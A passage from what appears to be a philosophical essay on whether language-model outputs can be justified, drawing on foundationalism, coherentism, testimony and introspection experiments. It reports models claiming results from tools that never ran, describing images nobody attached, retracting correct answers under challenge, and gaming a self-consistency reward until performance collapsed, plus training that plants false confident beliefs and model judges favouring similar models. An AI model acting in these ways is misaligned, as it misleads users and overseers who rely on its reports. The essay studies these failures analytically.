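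Arai and Tsugawa could best reply that a statistical description doesn't rule out a description in terms of norms. An outside observer could describe people's speech as a set of habits produced by past correction, while the people themselves treat some remarks as right and others as wrong. Arai and Tsugawa use a similar distinction between the viewpoints inside and outside a practice. If both descriptions can apply to people, the fact that a model computes probabilities can't by itself settle whether both apply to the model.

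Sambrotta's stronger point is that a model lacks the standing of a witness. A witness who repeatedly makes false statements loses credibility, may face a penalty, and knows that others will hold them to what they said. People can stop trusting a model, but they normally hold its developer or user responsible. Sambrotta doubts that chatbots speak on someone's behalf, because in typical conversations no clear person or organization vouches for the content. That seems right for a general chatbot discussing history, but less so for an airline's chatbot explaining the airline's own refund policy.

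#### Whether retracting is enough

Chatbots often withdraw a claim when a user challenges it. Sambrotta accepts this but doesn't think it means they take part in giving and asking for reasons. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, some models retracted correct answers indiscriminately, which gives Sambrotta's view some support. A program that always replied "You're right, I apologise" would pass any test that only counted retractions, but it would break the norm of withdrawal whenever the challenge was bad.

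A fairer test would credit a retraction only when the challenge is good, and would check whether the model also withdraws any claims that depended on the retracted one. For example, if a user shows that a local history page copied the date 1931 from a novel, the model should reconsider both the date and anything it wrote about the bridge's age.

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried something similar with one short answer from Claude Sonnet. He asked the model to suppose that a new finding contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss how its position might change, but it did not clearly withdraw the affected claims. As a close reading of one answer, the study shows what to look for more than how models generally behave.

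Even a model that passed such a test would differ from a person in how long a retraction lasts. Someone who learns that the date is wrong should stop repeating it to anyone. A chatbot's weights normally don't change during a conversation, so unless it has memory, the retraction applies only to that conversation and the chatbot may give the next user the old date. Developers could correct this by storing the evidence and supplying it in later conversations, which would make the system's retractions more reliable whether or not they amounted to real commitments.

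### Norms that developers publish

Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave, including how they should treat uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and should examine convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones. OpenAI's Model Spec, in versions from 2024 and 2025, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

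Unlike most benchmarks, OpenAI's ranking places not answering above answering wrongly. The ranking doesn't set how confident a model should be before it answers, but the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues included in their questions do. If a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above c/(1 + c), which is 90 per cent when c is 9. A sensible confidence threshold would be much higher for a drug dose than for a film recommendation.

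The ranking also depends on whether answers turn out to be right. A confident guess that happens to be correct ranks first, although it breaches the norm of warranted assertion, and a hedged answer that follows good but misleading evidence ranks fourth. Over many questions, a model that matches its confidence to its evidence should do better than one that guesses. But a single reply can rank highly through luck, so checking whether a model follows the norm requires a record of the evidence it had as well as the right answer.

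## Foundationalism and the search for a model's basic evidence

A foundational belief has to be justified without inference from other beliefs, and it has to help justify other beliefs. The belief that one has a headache easily meets the first requirement, because nobody infers it from evidence, but it supports few conclusions about anything else. The belief that a bridge is open would support many more, but it is harder to accept without asking how anyone knows. Foundationalists disagree about which beliefs can meet both requirements.

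Classical foundationalists start from experience. Bertrand Russell held that people are directly acquainted with their own sensations, but not with the physical world or the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most classical foundationalists allow no basic beliefs about the past, which leaves very little to support other beliefs. Modest foundationalists allow more basic beliefs. Michael Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, the person has some justification for believing it, unless they have a reason to doubt it, called a defeater. Seeming differs from believing, since the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

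Reliabilists need neither acquaintance nor seemings. In Alvin Goldman's early version, a belief is basic if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs and that takes something other than beliefs as input, such as light reaching the eye. Inference passes on justification if it usually leads from true beliefs to true beliefs.

A language model has four candidates for basic evidence: its training text, the words in its context, the results of tools and sensors, and its own internal states.

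### Training text

A model that answers from recall no longer has its training text, only a tendency to produce "1931" when someone asks about the bridge. This is a little like remembering a date but not where one learned it, and the model need not infer the date from any other claim. Huemer would let a person rely on such an apparent memory because it seems true to them. But he takes these seemings to be experiences, and nobody has established that models have experiences.

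One could replace the seeming with a functional state, such as high confidence in the answer 1931, but that would justify too much. Slocum and colleagues made models firmly confident in false claims by training them on invented documents, and that confidence would then count as justification for those claims. Philosophers raise a similar objection to the view that merely believing something gives a person some justification for it. Someone who becomes sure, without evidence, that a beach has an even number of grains of sand still has no reason to believe it.

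Where a seeming comes from may also affect whether it justifies a belief. If Jill's fear that Jack is angry makes his face look angry to her, many philosophers doubt that the look justifies her belief that he is angry. Training that rewards confident or agreeable replies could affect a model's recall in a similar way.

Recall is therefore a weak foundation on the classical and modest views, and a reliabilist would have to measure how reliable it is. It is most likely to justify a claim about a stable fact that many texts repeat. Evidence that few texts mention the fact, or that it has changed since training, would defeat that justification. So would a different answer when someone repeats the question.

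### From "the context says p" to p

The words in the context are a better candidate for basic evidence, because the model receives them directly. It can write "The page gives 1931" without inferring this from another claim. It can still be wrong, since models miscount letters and overlook passages in long prompts. But most foundationalists now accept that basic beliefs can be mistaken. A sign that the software cut the page short would be a defeater, as would evidence that a user had typed the words and labelled them as the city's page.

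This foundation supports claims about the text. A claim about the bridge needs another premise:

1. The page says that the bridge opened in 1931.
2. If the page says so, the bridge probably did open in 1931.
3. So the bridge probably opened in 1931.

The context supplies the first premise but not the second. If pages of this kind are right 70 per cent of the time, the date is 70 per cent likely to be right, even if the model reads the page without error. Adding "All dates on this page are accurate" to the page wouldn't supply the second premise, because the context would then show only that the page contains that sentence.

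### Whether testimony needs independent support

Reductionists about testimony, following David Hume, think that a hearer needs independent grounds for the second premise. For example, a traveller may have found that the station is usually where people say it is. Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think that a hearer may believe what others say unless there is reason to doubt it.

Reductionism is hard to satisfy even for people, who have checked only a tiny part of what others have told them, and it seems impossible for a model trained only on text. Such a model can compare one page with another, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models that learned to rely more on statements carrying a mark that had accompanied confirmed statements. But the confirmation was also text. If reductionists require grounds that don't come from any testimony, a text-only model has no justified claims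 about bridges, however often it is right.

Tools make a more limited reduction possible. A system could compare a year of the city's closure notices with traffic counts from the same days. If traffic stopped on 49 of the 50 days with a notice, the system would have evidence, independent of the city's word, that the notices are reliable. The counts would need support of their own, but they would not be more testimony.

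Anti-reductionists see no defect in starting from testimony. For them, the important question is how a model responds to reasons for doubt. Models did poorly at this in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always adopted the false answer in a sentence they were given, although they could recall many of the correct answers. A person who sincerely accepted the false answer, rather than just reporting what the sentence said, would lose the default right to trust the sentence.

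#### The model as a source

People who rely on a chatbot face the same question about its replies. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the common view that machines cannot testify: testifiers must intend to convey something, be answerable to others as rational agents, and be capable of betraying trust. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who discovers a machine is speaking can still have good reason to believe the train times.

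Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine generates and delivers without direct human involvement and that seem to the listener like a human's. This avoids treating the machine as a person, but it doesn't settle when to believe such statements, because a train time, for example, is no more likely to be right when the voice announcing it sounds human.

At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco discussed four models of how people might gain knowledge from generative AI. In the bridge case, they could work like this:

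| Greco's model | How a commuter might come to know that the bridge is open |
|---|---|
| External instrument | The commuter reads the chatbot's output like a thermometer and needs reason to think it accurate |
| Artificial agent | The chatbot counts as a knower and passes its knowledge on |
| Extended agent | The chatbot is part of the commuter's own thinking, as a notebook might be |
| Group agent | The chatbot belongs to a group that knows, such as a transport authority with its staff and sensors |

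Greco suggested that different models may suit different technologies. This seems sensible because a chatbot that only looks up traffic counts resembles an instrument, while one that the transport authority runs and checks is easier to treat as part of a group.

Edward Mark, who also spoke at UC Irvine, proposed that a language model's outputs are indirect reports of what some speaker would say. On his account, a person can justifiably believe a chatbot's claim if four conditions hold: the speaker is an authority on the subject, the speaker has asserted the claim somewhere, the model reliably reports what the speaker meant, and the person justifiably believes that the model reports it reliably.

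This works well when a chatbot passes on a notice from the bridge authority, because the authority's expertise helps justify the step from "the authority says p" to p. It works less well for recall, which may blend the work of thousands of writers, and for new answers. If nobody has calculated the average age of a city's bridges, no authority has asserted it, even if an expert would give the same figure when asked. Mark's second condition is therefore stricter than his idea of reporting what somebody would say. His fourth condition is close to reductionism, because it requires the commuter to have a reason to trust the model.

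### Sensors, images and Sellars's dilemma

A traffic sensor responds to vehicles, so its reading doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. But the reading usually reaches the model as text, such as "1,200 vehicles an hour". The model can report without inference that the service returned this figure. To conclude that the bridge is open, it also needs the premise that the service is reliable. A stale timestamp or a broken sensor would undermine that premise.

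A photograph, by contrast, reaches the model before anyone has described it. Laurence BonJour, drawing on Wilfrid Sellars, posed a dilemma for starting points of this kind. Suppose the photograph shows a lowered barrier at a bridge. If the model's first internal state merely encodes patterns of light and dark, it doesn't represent anything as being the case. It can cause the model to write "The bridge is closed", but it is hard to see how it could be a reason for that claim. If the state instead represents that the barrier is down, it can be a reason, but it can also be wrong, so it needs justification itself.

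Finding the layer at which "the barrier is down" first appears wouldn't solve the problem. The earlier states have no such content that could serve as a reason, and the state at that layer itself needs support.

Classical foundationalists reply that several kinds of awareness can together justify a belief that none could justify alone. In Richard Fumerton's version, a person in pain is directly aware of the pain, of the thought "I am in pain" and of the match between them. A model describing a barrier in a photograph doesn't seem to have anything equivalent. A second program could compare the photograph with the description, but its verdict might also be wrong. Modest foundationalists reply that seemings have content but are not the kind of thing that needs justification. Critics ask why a seeming should then justify a belief when a fear of ghosts, which also has content, does not.

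#### What reliabilism would require

Reliabilists reply that the first state doesn't have to be a reason. Light on the retina isn't a reason, but a belief it causes can be justified if the whole process usually leads to the truth. The same could be true of a model with a camera, but someone would have to measure its reliability on a particular kind of question under normal conditions of use, including cases where a photograph fails to arrive.

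Whether a model's recall counts as reliable depends on how the model produces its answers. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, about 53 per cent of GPT-5's answers were right. When it answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, 75 per cent of its remaining answers were right. A reliabilist could reasonably accept the second process and reject the first.

Reliabilists also require that no defeater be available. Goldman suggested that this means the believer had no reliable process available that would have led them to withhold the belief. Answering a question twice and comparing the answers is arguably such a process. If so, an answer is unjustified when the software could have run this check and the check would have blocked it, even if the model's recall is usually reliable. Whether a claim is justified would then depend partly on how developers built the system. This seems right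 for the same reason that people blame a doctor for not reading a chart that was within reach.

Nikolaj Pedersen argued at UC Irvine that reliability isn't enough for knowledge, because a belief must also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Image classifiers can misidentify a picture after its pixels are changed in ways people cannot see, so he concludes that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge. How far this applies to a barrier camera depends on how often such changes occur in ordinary pictures, or on whether anyone has a motive to make them.

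Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models come close to meeting reliabilist standards but argues that they lack reflective justification, which involves understanding the reasons for a claim. On this view, models pass on information that people have already justified, and people who depend on them may stop trying to understand it. The idea of prior justification fits the bridge's opening date but not a traffic count from two minutes ago, which nobody had justified before the model received it.

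Requiring believers to have access to their reasons can also start a new regress. If a belief is justified only when the believer knows that it has a certain feature and that beliefs with this feature are usually true, that knowledge needs justification too. BonJour originally used this argument against foundationalism, but it threatens any theory with such a strong requirement.

### Whether models can detect their own states

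Beliefs about one's own sensations are the classical foundationalist's best examples of basic beliefs, so a model that could report its internal states might have something similar. Conversation alone can't show that a model can do this, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts and the model can imitate them. In experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025, researchers changed a model's internal state and checked whether its reports changed (Lindsey 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

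The method is called concept injection. To inject "bread", the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it processed "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. They added the result to one layer's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the word. The order mattered because a model that had already written "bread" could have inferred the injection from its own reply.

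Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. When nothing was injected, Anthropic's released models never reported an injected concept in 100 trials. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

Several groups have since tested other models. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) removed the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on traces left from earlier in the conversation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*,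 2026) asked models which of ten words, if any, had been altered.

| Study | Model and condition | With an injection | False reports without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% detected and named | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, by layer | 3.6–53.9% detected, 1.3–13.9% named | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, by layer | 4.3–31.7% detected, 0.7–12.9% named | 0 of 50 |
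| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, brief prompt | 0.3% detected | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same, with a text on how models could introspect | 39.9% detected | 0.8% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 10.8% detected | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% detected | 7.3% |
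| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, base model | About 40% detected | 42.3% |
| Zou and colleagues | Three smaller models, averages | 44–66% located | 11–37% |

Where false reports are rare, a "yes" is much better evidence than a "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model detects 20 per cent of the injections and never reports one falsely. A "yes" then makes an injection certain, but a "no" lowers its probability only from 50 to 44 per cent. The control samples are also small, and no false reports in 30 trials is compatible with a false-report rate of nearly 10 per cent.

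A "no" is weak evidence partly because later training makes it the default reply. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. The chat version learned to deny injections, and an injection has to overcome the internal features that produce the denial for the model to report it. False reports also depend on the format of the question. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the digits that labelled the ten words, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported a change in 87 per cent of the trials without one.

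#### What the models detect

A model that correctly reports an injected concept may have detected only that something unusual happened. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance without identifying the concept, and then guesses. In one of the settings where it detected injections best, it also said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

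Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more sensitivity to content. When their model was given a list of nine concepts, its internal states indicated the injected one nearly every time for "programming" and 89 per cent of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". However, injecting a concept makes related words more probable, so the model can choose the right word without recognising that a concept was injected.

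In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models could tell an injected thought from an odd prompt. In some trials they injected nothing and instead told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart.

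Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a state that represents another of the model's states. A simple rule that printed "My activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold could detect injections reliably without any such state. Reliabilists could count the rule's reports as well founded, while many internalists would not. The experiments can measure a report's reliability, but they can't settle this disagreement about justification.

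They also re-examined a study in which models predicted how strongly their internal states favoured a recalled fact or a conflicting statement in the prompt. The models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Simple classifiers that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50 to 57 per cent of the time. The models' successes therefore don't show that they had inspected their own states.

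*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the closest test to asking a person whether they have a headache. The researcher injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable in its activations where it formed its answer. But the model reported the state more often than matched controls did in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. After training, it could name the state without error.

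A classifier can easily find some states inside a model that the model cannot reliably report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple classifier to identify which one. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1 per cent. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time for changes in the first layer, but only 37.7 per cent for changes a few layers later. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network, so locating a change may require only an easily read trace, not a general ability to inspect internal states.

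A model's report on itself can thus be non-inferential, and in a few artificial settings a "yes" is fairly reliable. But such a report supports claims about the model, not about the bridge. A person's belief that they believe it is raining can be basic even if they have no good reason to think it is raining. Similarly, a model could correctly report that it is confident the bridge opened in 1931, but the report would support that date only if the model's confidence tends to match its accuracy.

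## Coherentism and what agreement among outputs can show

Nothing that might serve as a model's basic evidence supports a claim about the bridge without further claims. Coherentists would expect this, because they think beliefs justify one another. A model's answer that the bridge opened in 1931 may fit its other answers about the architect, the first toll and the ferry the bridge replaced. The model may also give the same date every time someone asks. Developers already use this kind of agreement to choose between answers and flag doubtful ones.

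### BonJour's theory

Laurence BonJour developed one of the best-known versions of coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, lists four conditions that a justified belief about the world has to meet:

- It belongs to a system of beliefs that somebody actually holds.
- The system contains beliefs that work as observations.
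- The system is highly coherent, and more coherent than any alternative that also contains such observations.
- The person grasps that the system is coherent, and this is ultimately why they keep the belief.

The condition about observations is a response to the isolation objection. Coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to each other, so a system could be perfectly coherent while, in BonJour's words, "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone at the opera who still believes they are climbing a mountain. Their experience has changed but their beliefs have not, so the beliefs fit together as well as before.

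A related objection is that any coherent system has equally coherent rivals that contradict it. A language model can write several such rivals in a minute. If asked for three histories of an imaginary bridge, it can give each a different architect, opening date and toll without any of the histories contradicting itself.

BonJour's reply relies on "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to a person without any inference. Someone glances at a desk and believes that there is a red book on it. As Hauptli explains, BonJour thought that this person could defend the belief with an argument:

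1. I have a spontaneous visual belief that there is a red book on the desk.
2. The viewing conditions are normal.
3. In these conditions, spontaneous visual beliefs about ordinary objects are very likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

When a person sees a book, the book causes the belief that it is there, but other beliefs justify it, including what the person knows about eyesight and lighting. This justification would fail for someone in a hall of mirrors, or for someone who is bad at recognizing cars and thinks a passing one is a Lotus. Under BonJour's Observation Requirement, a system of beliefs can contain knowledge of the world only if it treats some kinds of spontaneous belief as reliable.

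### What could count as an observation in a model

A recalled date comes to a model without inference, and BonJour justified memories in much the same way as observations. But old text caused the recall, so the model can't learn about today's traffic from it. A traffic record is a better candidate for an observation, because the model could defend a claim based on it with an argument like the one about the red book.

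BonJour also required believers to recognise observations of the relevant kind and distinguish them from other beliefs. Models often can't do this. In Gurram's tests, some models reported results from tools that had never run. *Mirage*, a Stanford paper, found that leading models described images nobody had attached.

BonJour thought very specific content was one sign of a spontaneous belief. A chemist may predict a milky-white precipitate in a test tube, but on looking will see a particular shade of white settling in particular swirls. This sign is of little use for models, since those in *Mirage* gave number plates and expiry dates for missing images.

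A fabricated reading can therefore pass for an observation if the only test is how it fits the model's other claims. BonJour came to see the same weakness in his own theory, and in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997) he concedes that a coherentist can secure only "a semblance of empirical input". A rival system can also contain the claim that its observations are spontaneous and reliable. In 1985 he had replied that an invented system would not stay coherent if somebody held it and kept observing. He later decided that this reply assumed a direct awareness of one's own beliefs, which a coherentist isn't entitled to assume, and he gave up coherentism.

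Haack (1997) argues in *Reply to BonJour* that the Observation Requirement has two readings. On the first, the system only has to include the belief that some of its beliefs come from experience, so the theory is coherentist but doesn't guarantee any input from experience. On the second, some of the beliefs really have to come from experience, which guarantees input but means that justification no longer depends only on relations among beliefs.

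Developers can adopt the second reading if the program around the model records which calls ran and which files arrived. A claim about traffic would then count as justified only if the log showed a real result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a coherentist could accept something like this. Experience would be necessary for justification but would justify nothing alone, and the rest of the system would do the justifying. For a model, a log entry would then play about the same role that BonJour wanted observation to play, and the model would not have to recognise its own input.

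### How much matching reports are worth

In 1946, C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Mistaken witnesses would rarely tell the same story, because there are so many false ones they could tell. Lewis thought each witness still needed a little credibility to begin with, but BonJour held that independence was enough.

Suppose that ten people are equally likely to have committed a robbery. A witness names the culprit with probability 0.4 and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. She names Jones. If Jones did it, the probability of this report was 0.4, and if he didn't, it was 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The report is six times as likely if he is guilty, so it raises the odds of his guilt from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 per cent. If a second, independent witness of the same quality also names him, the odds become 36:9,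 a probability of 80 per cent.

Suppose the second witness copies the first witness half the time. She would then name Jones with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if he is guilty and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.533 if he isn't. Her report is only 1.31 times as likely if he is guilty as if he isn't, so the probability of his guilt rises from 40 to 47 per cent.

| Reports that name Jones | Probability that Jones did it |
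|---|---|
| One witness, right 40% of the time | 40% |
| Two such witnesses, independent | 80% |
| Two such witnesses, the second copying half the time | 47% |
| Two such witnesses, the second always copying | 40% |
| Two independent witnesses, each right 10% of the time | 10% |
| Two independent witnesses, each right 5% of the time | 2% |

With ten suspects, a witness who is right 10 per cent of the time does no better than chance, so Jones's guilt doesn't become more likely however many such witnesses name him. If the witnesses do worse than chance, their agreement makes his guilt less likely.

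The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Michael Huemer (1997) with the first argument that Lewis was right and Erik Olsson (2002) with a more general proof. If two reports of A are independent given that A is true and also given that A is false, their likelihood ratios multiply. If neither report alone would change the probability of A, both ratios are 1, so the two together can't change it either. Huemer later rejected this way of defining independence and credibility. His new definitions leave room for coherence to justify beliefs from scratch, though he has not shown that it does. Ted Poston argues that the result doesn't apply to theories that define coherence by how well beliefs explain each other. The result applies well to methods that count matching answers, because such answers resemble witness reports.

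#### Coherence scores and truth

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no general coherence score guarantees that a higher-scoring set of claims is more likely to be true as a whole, even when the sources are independent, individually credible and equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of sets in which one set is more probable when the sources are fairly unreliable and the other is more probable when they are more reliable. Any fixed ranking of such a pair by coherence must therefore be wrong at one of the two levels of reliability.

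A simple case shows the difficulty for a measure that Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999. It divides the probability that two claims are both true by the probability this would have if they were unrelated:

coherence of A and B = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

When two reports have the same content, A, this measure of coherence equals 1/P(A), so agreement on a less probable claim counts as more coherent. Suppose two independent sensors each report a closure 90 per cent of the time when a bridge is closed and 10 per cent of the time when it is open. Both now report a closure. If the bridge is closed one day in five, the coherence is 5 and the report is 95 per cent likely to be true. If it is closed one day in a hundred, the coherence is 100 but the report is only 45 per cent likely to be true.

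Coherence can still be a useful guide. The encyclopedia cites simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence, by almost all the established measures, usually went with higher probability. Incoherence is also often a good reason to reexamine one's beliefs. But to calculate a probability from agreement, one has to know how often the sources are wrong and how often they make the same mistake.

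### Voting over a model's own answers

The simplest way to use agreement is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this with multi-step reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had the model choose its words with some randomness so that it reached answers by different routes. On a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM got 56.5 per cent right with a single answer and 74.4 per cent with the most common of 40 answers.

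Lewis's argument explains why voting works well in arithmetic. The many ways to go wrong usually lead to different numbers, while sound methods lead to the same one. Mistakes about facts are less scattered if the training text contains a popular error. Suppose a model gives the correct date, 1931, in 30 per cent of its answers, 1933 in 50 per cent, and various other dates in the rest. A single answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, but a vote over 100 answers will choose the wrong date, 1933, about 99 per cent of the time.

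The 100 answers are independent in that the software draws each one separately. But they all come from the same weights, so asking again is like questioning one witness repeatedly. Enough answers establish very accurately what the model tends to say, and further ones add almost no information about the bridge.

Kalai and colleagues' check compares two answers from the same model and has the same limit. It missed roughly a third of GPT-5's errors, presumably because in those cases the model usually made the same mistake twice.

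#### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used disagreement as a warning. Their method generates several answers and groups those that mean the same, so that "1931" and "It opened in 1931" count together. Two answers belong in one group if a language model judges that each implies the other. The simplest version of the score depends on the share p of the answers that falls in each group:

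semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

If six answers out of ten give 1931, three give 1933 and one gives 1928, the semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten give the same date, it is zero. In the researchers' experiments, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 69 per cent for a measure based on the answers' wording instead of their meaning.

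The score is also zero if all ten answers give 1933. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and not errors that a model learned from its training text. High entropy is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but low entropy is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

#### Training a model to agree with itself

Agreement becomes less useful as evidence when developers train a model to produce it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models when their answers to mathematics problems matched their own most common answer, with no answer key. Accuracy rose at first, in some cases about as much as when models were trained with correct answers. With longer training, the models learned to earn the reward without solving the problems, and their performance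 collapsed. Their answers had become more coherent but less connected to the mathematics, much as one would expect from the isolation objection.

### Looking for consistency inside a model

The fact-checking classifiers that read a model's internal states learned from claims already labeled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true.

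For each question they gave the model two versions, such as "Did the bridge open in 1931? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". They recorded the model's internal states for both and trained a small classifier to turn each state into a probability. The training minimised:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part stops the classifier from giving 0.5 to everything, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' ordinary answers.

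Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also score 0.01, so the method can separate the two groups without determining which one is true. A more serious problem is that many features besides truth change between a statement and its denial. Researchers at Google DeepMind demonstrated this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the prompts, the classifier often learned to detect the added word. When the prompts mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn her opinion instead of the truth. They also proved that the consistency condition alone doesn't favour truth over such features.

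This is a numerical version of the alternative systems objection. The statements can be divided consistently by whether they are true or by whether Alice agrees with them, so choosing between the two divisions requires some criterion other than consistency.

#### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, relied on what the model had already learned to make this choice. Their method starts with a few randomly labelled examples and searches for a set of labels with a high score:

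score = α × Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which the researchers call mutual predictability. The number α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. At each step, the software picks an example, has the model label it based on the others, repairs contradictions and usually keeps the change if the score improves.

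The researchers then trained models on the labels. On tests of mathematical solutions, common misconceptions and helpful replies, these models did as well as models trained on the tests' reference labels and better than models trained on labels from paid crowdworkers. The success on misconceptions is encouraging because one might expect popular falsehoods to support each other. However, the misconceptions test had been public since 2021, so some of its answers may have been in the models' training text.

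The method did no better than chance at producing labels for an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing led the model to settle on that distinction over others. Mutual predictability can therefore bring out a distinction that the model has already learned well, but it can't supply a missing one. It also offers little protection against mistaken beliefs that fit together. If a model has learned a false chronology for a town, false labels for the bridge, the station and the town hall may predict each other perfectly.

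### When different models make the same mistake

Different models are less like independent witnesses than they seem, because developers train them on overlapping text, often use similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

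Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even across companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. It adds that models used as judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, so replacing a vote with a judge doesn't remove the problem.

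Correlated errors can make agreement between models much less reliable. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 4 per cent, choosing the same wrong option on 1.3 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore wrong 2 per cent of the time. Now suppose they find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong on 12 per cent, and they choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of those cases. They then agree on the right answer for 72 per cent of questions and on a wrong one for 7.2 per cent, so when they agree, they are wrong 9 per cent of the time.

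Models can also agree on questions that have no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes asking 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most replies compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. No fact about time makes a river the correct answer, so the agreement must come from what the models have in common.

*Consensus Is Not Verification* (2026) tested voting among model outputs on questions whose answers no program can check. Across five benchmarks, voting gave no consistent improvement over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation, and often strengthened shared misconceptions. Different models' outputs were correlated even when the prompt was a random string and the models had to respond randomly. When uncertain, the models were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the truth.

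Voting still brings large gains in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A developer can estimate how far to trust a vote by testing the models on questions with known answers and counting how often they agree on a wrong answer. The test questions should be of the same kind as those put to the vote, since models that rarely share errors in arithmetic may share many about local history. A source with different weaknesses, such as the bridge authority's records, will usually add more than another model.

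### Coherent explanations that do not match the data

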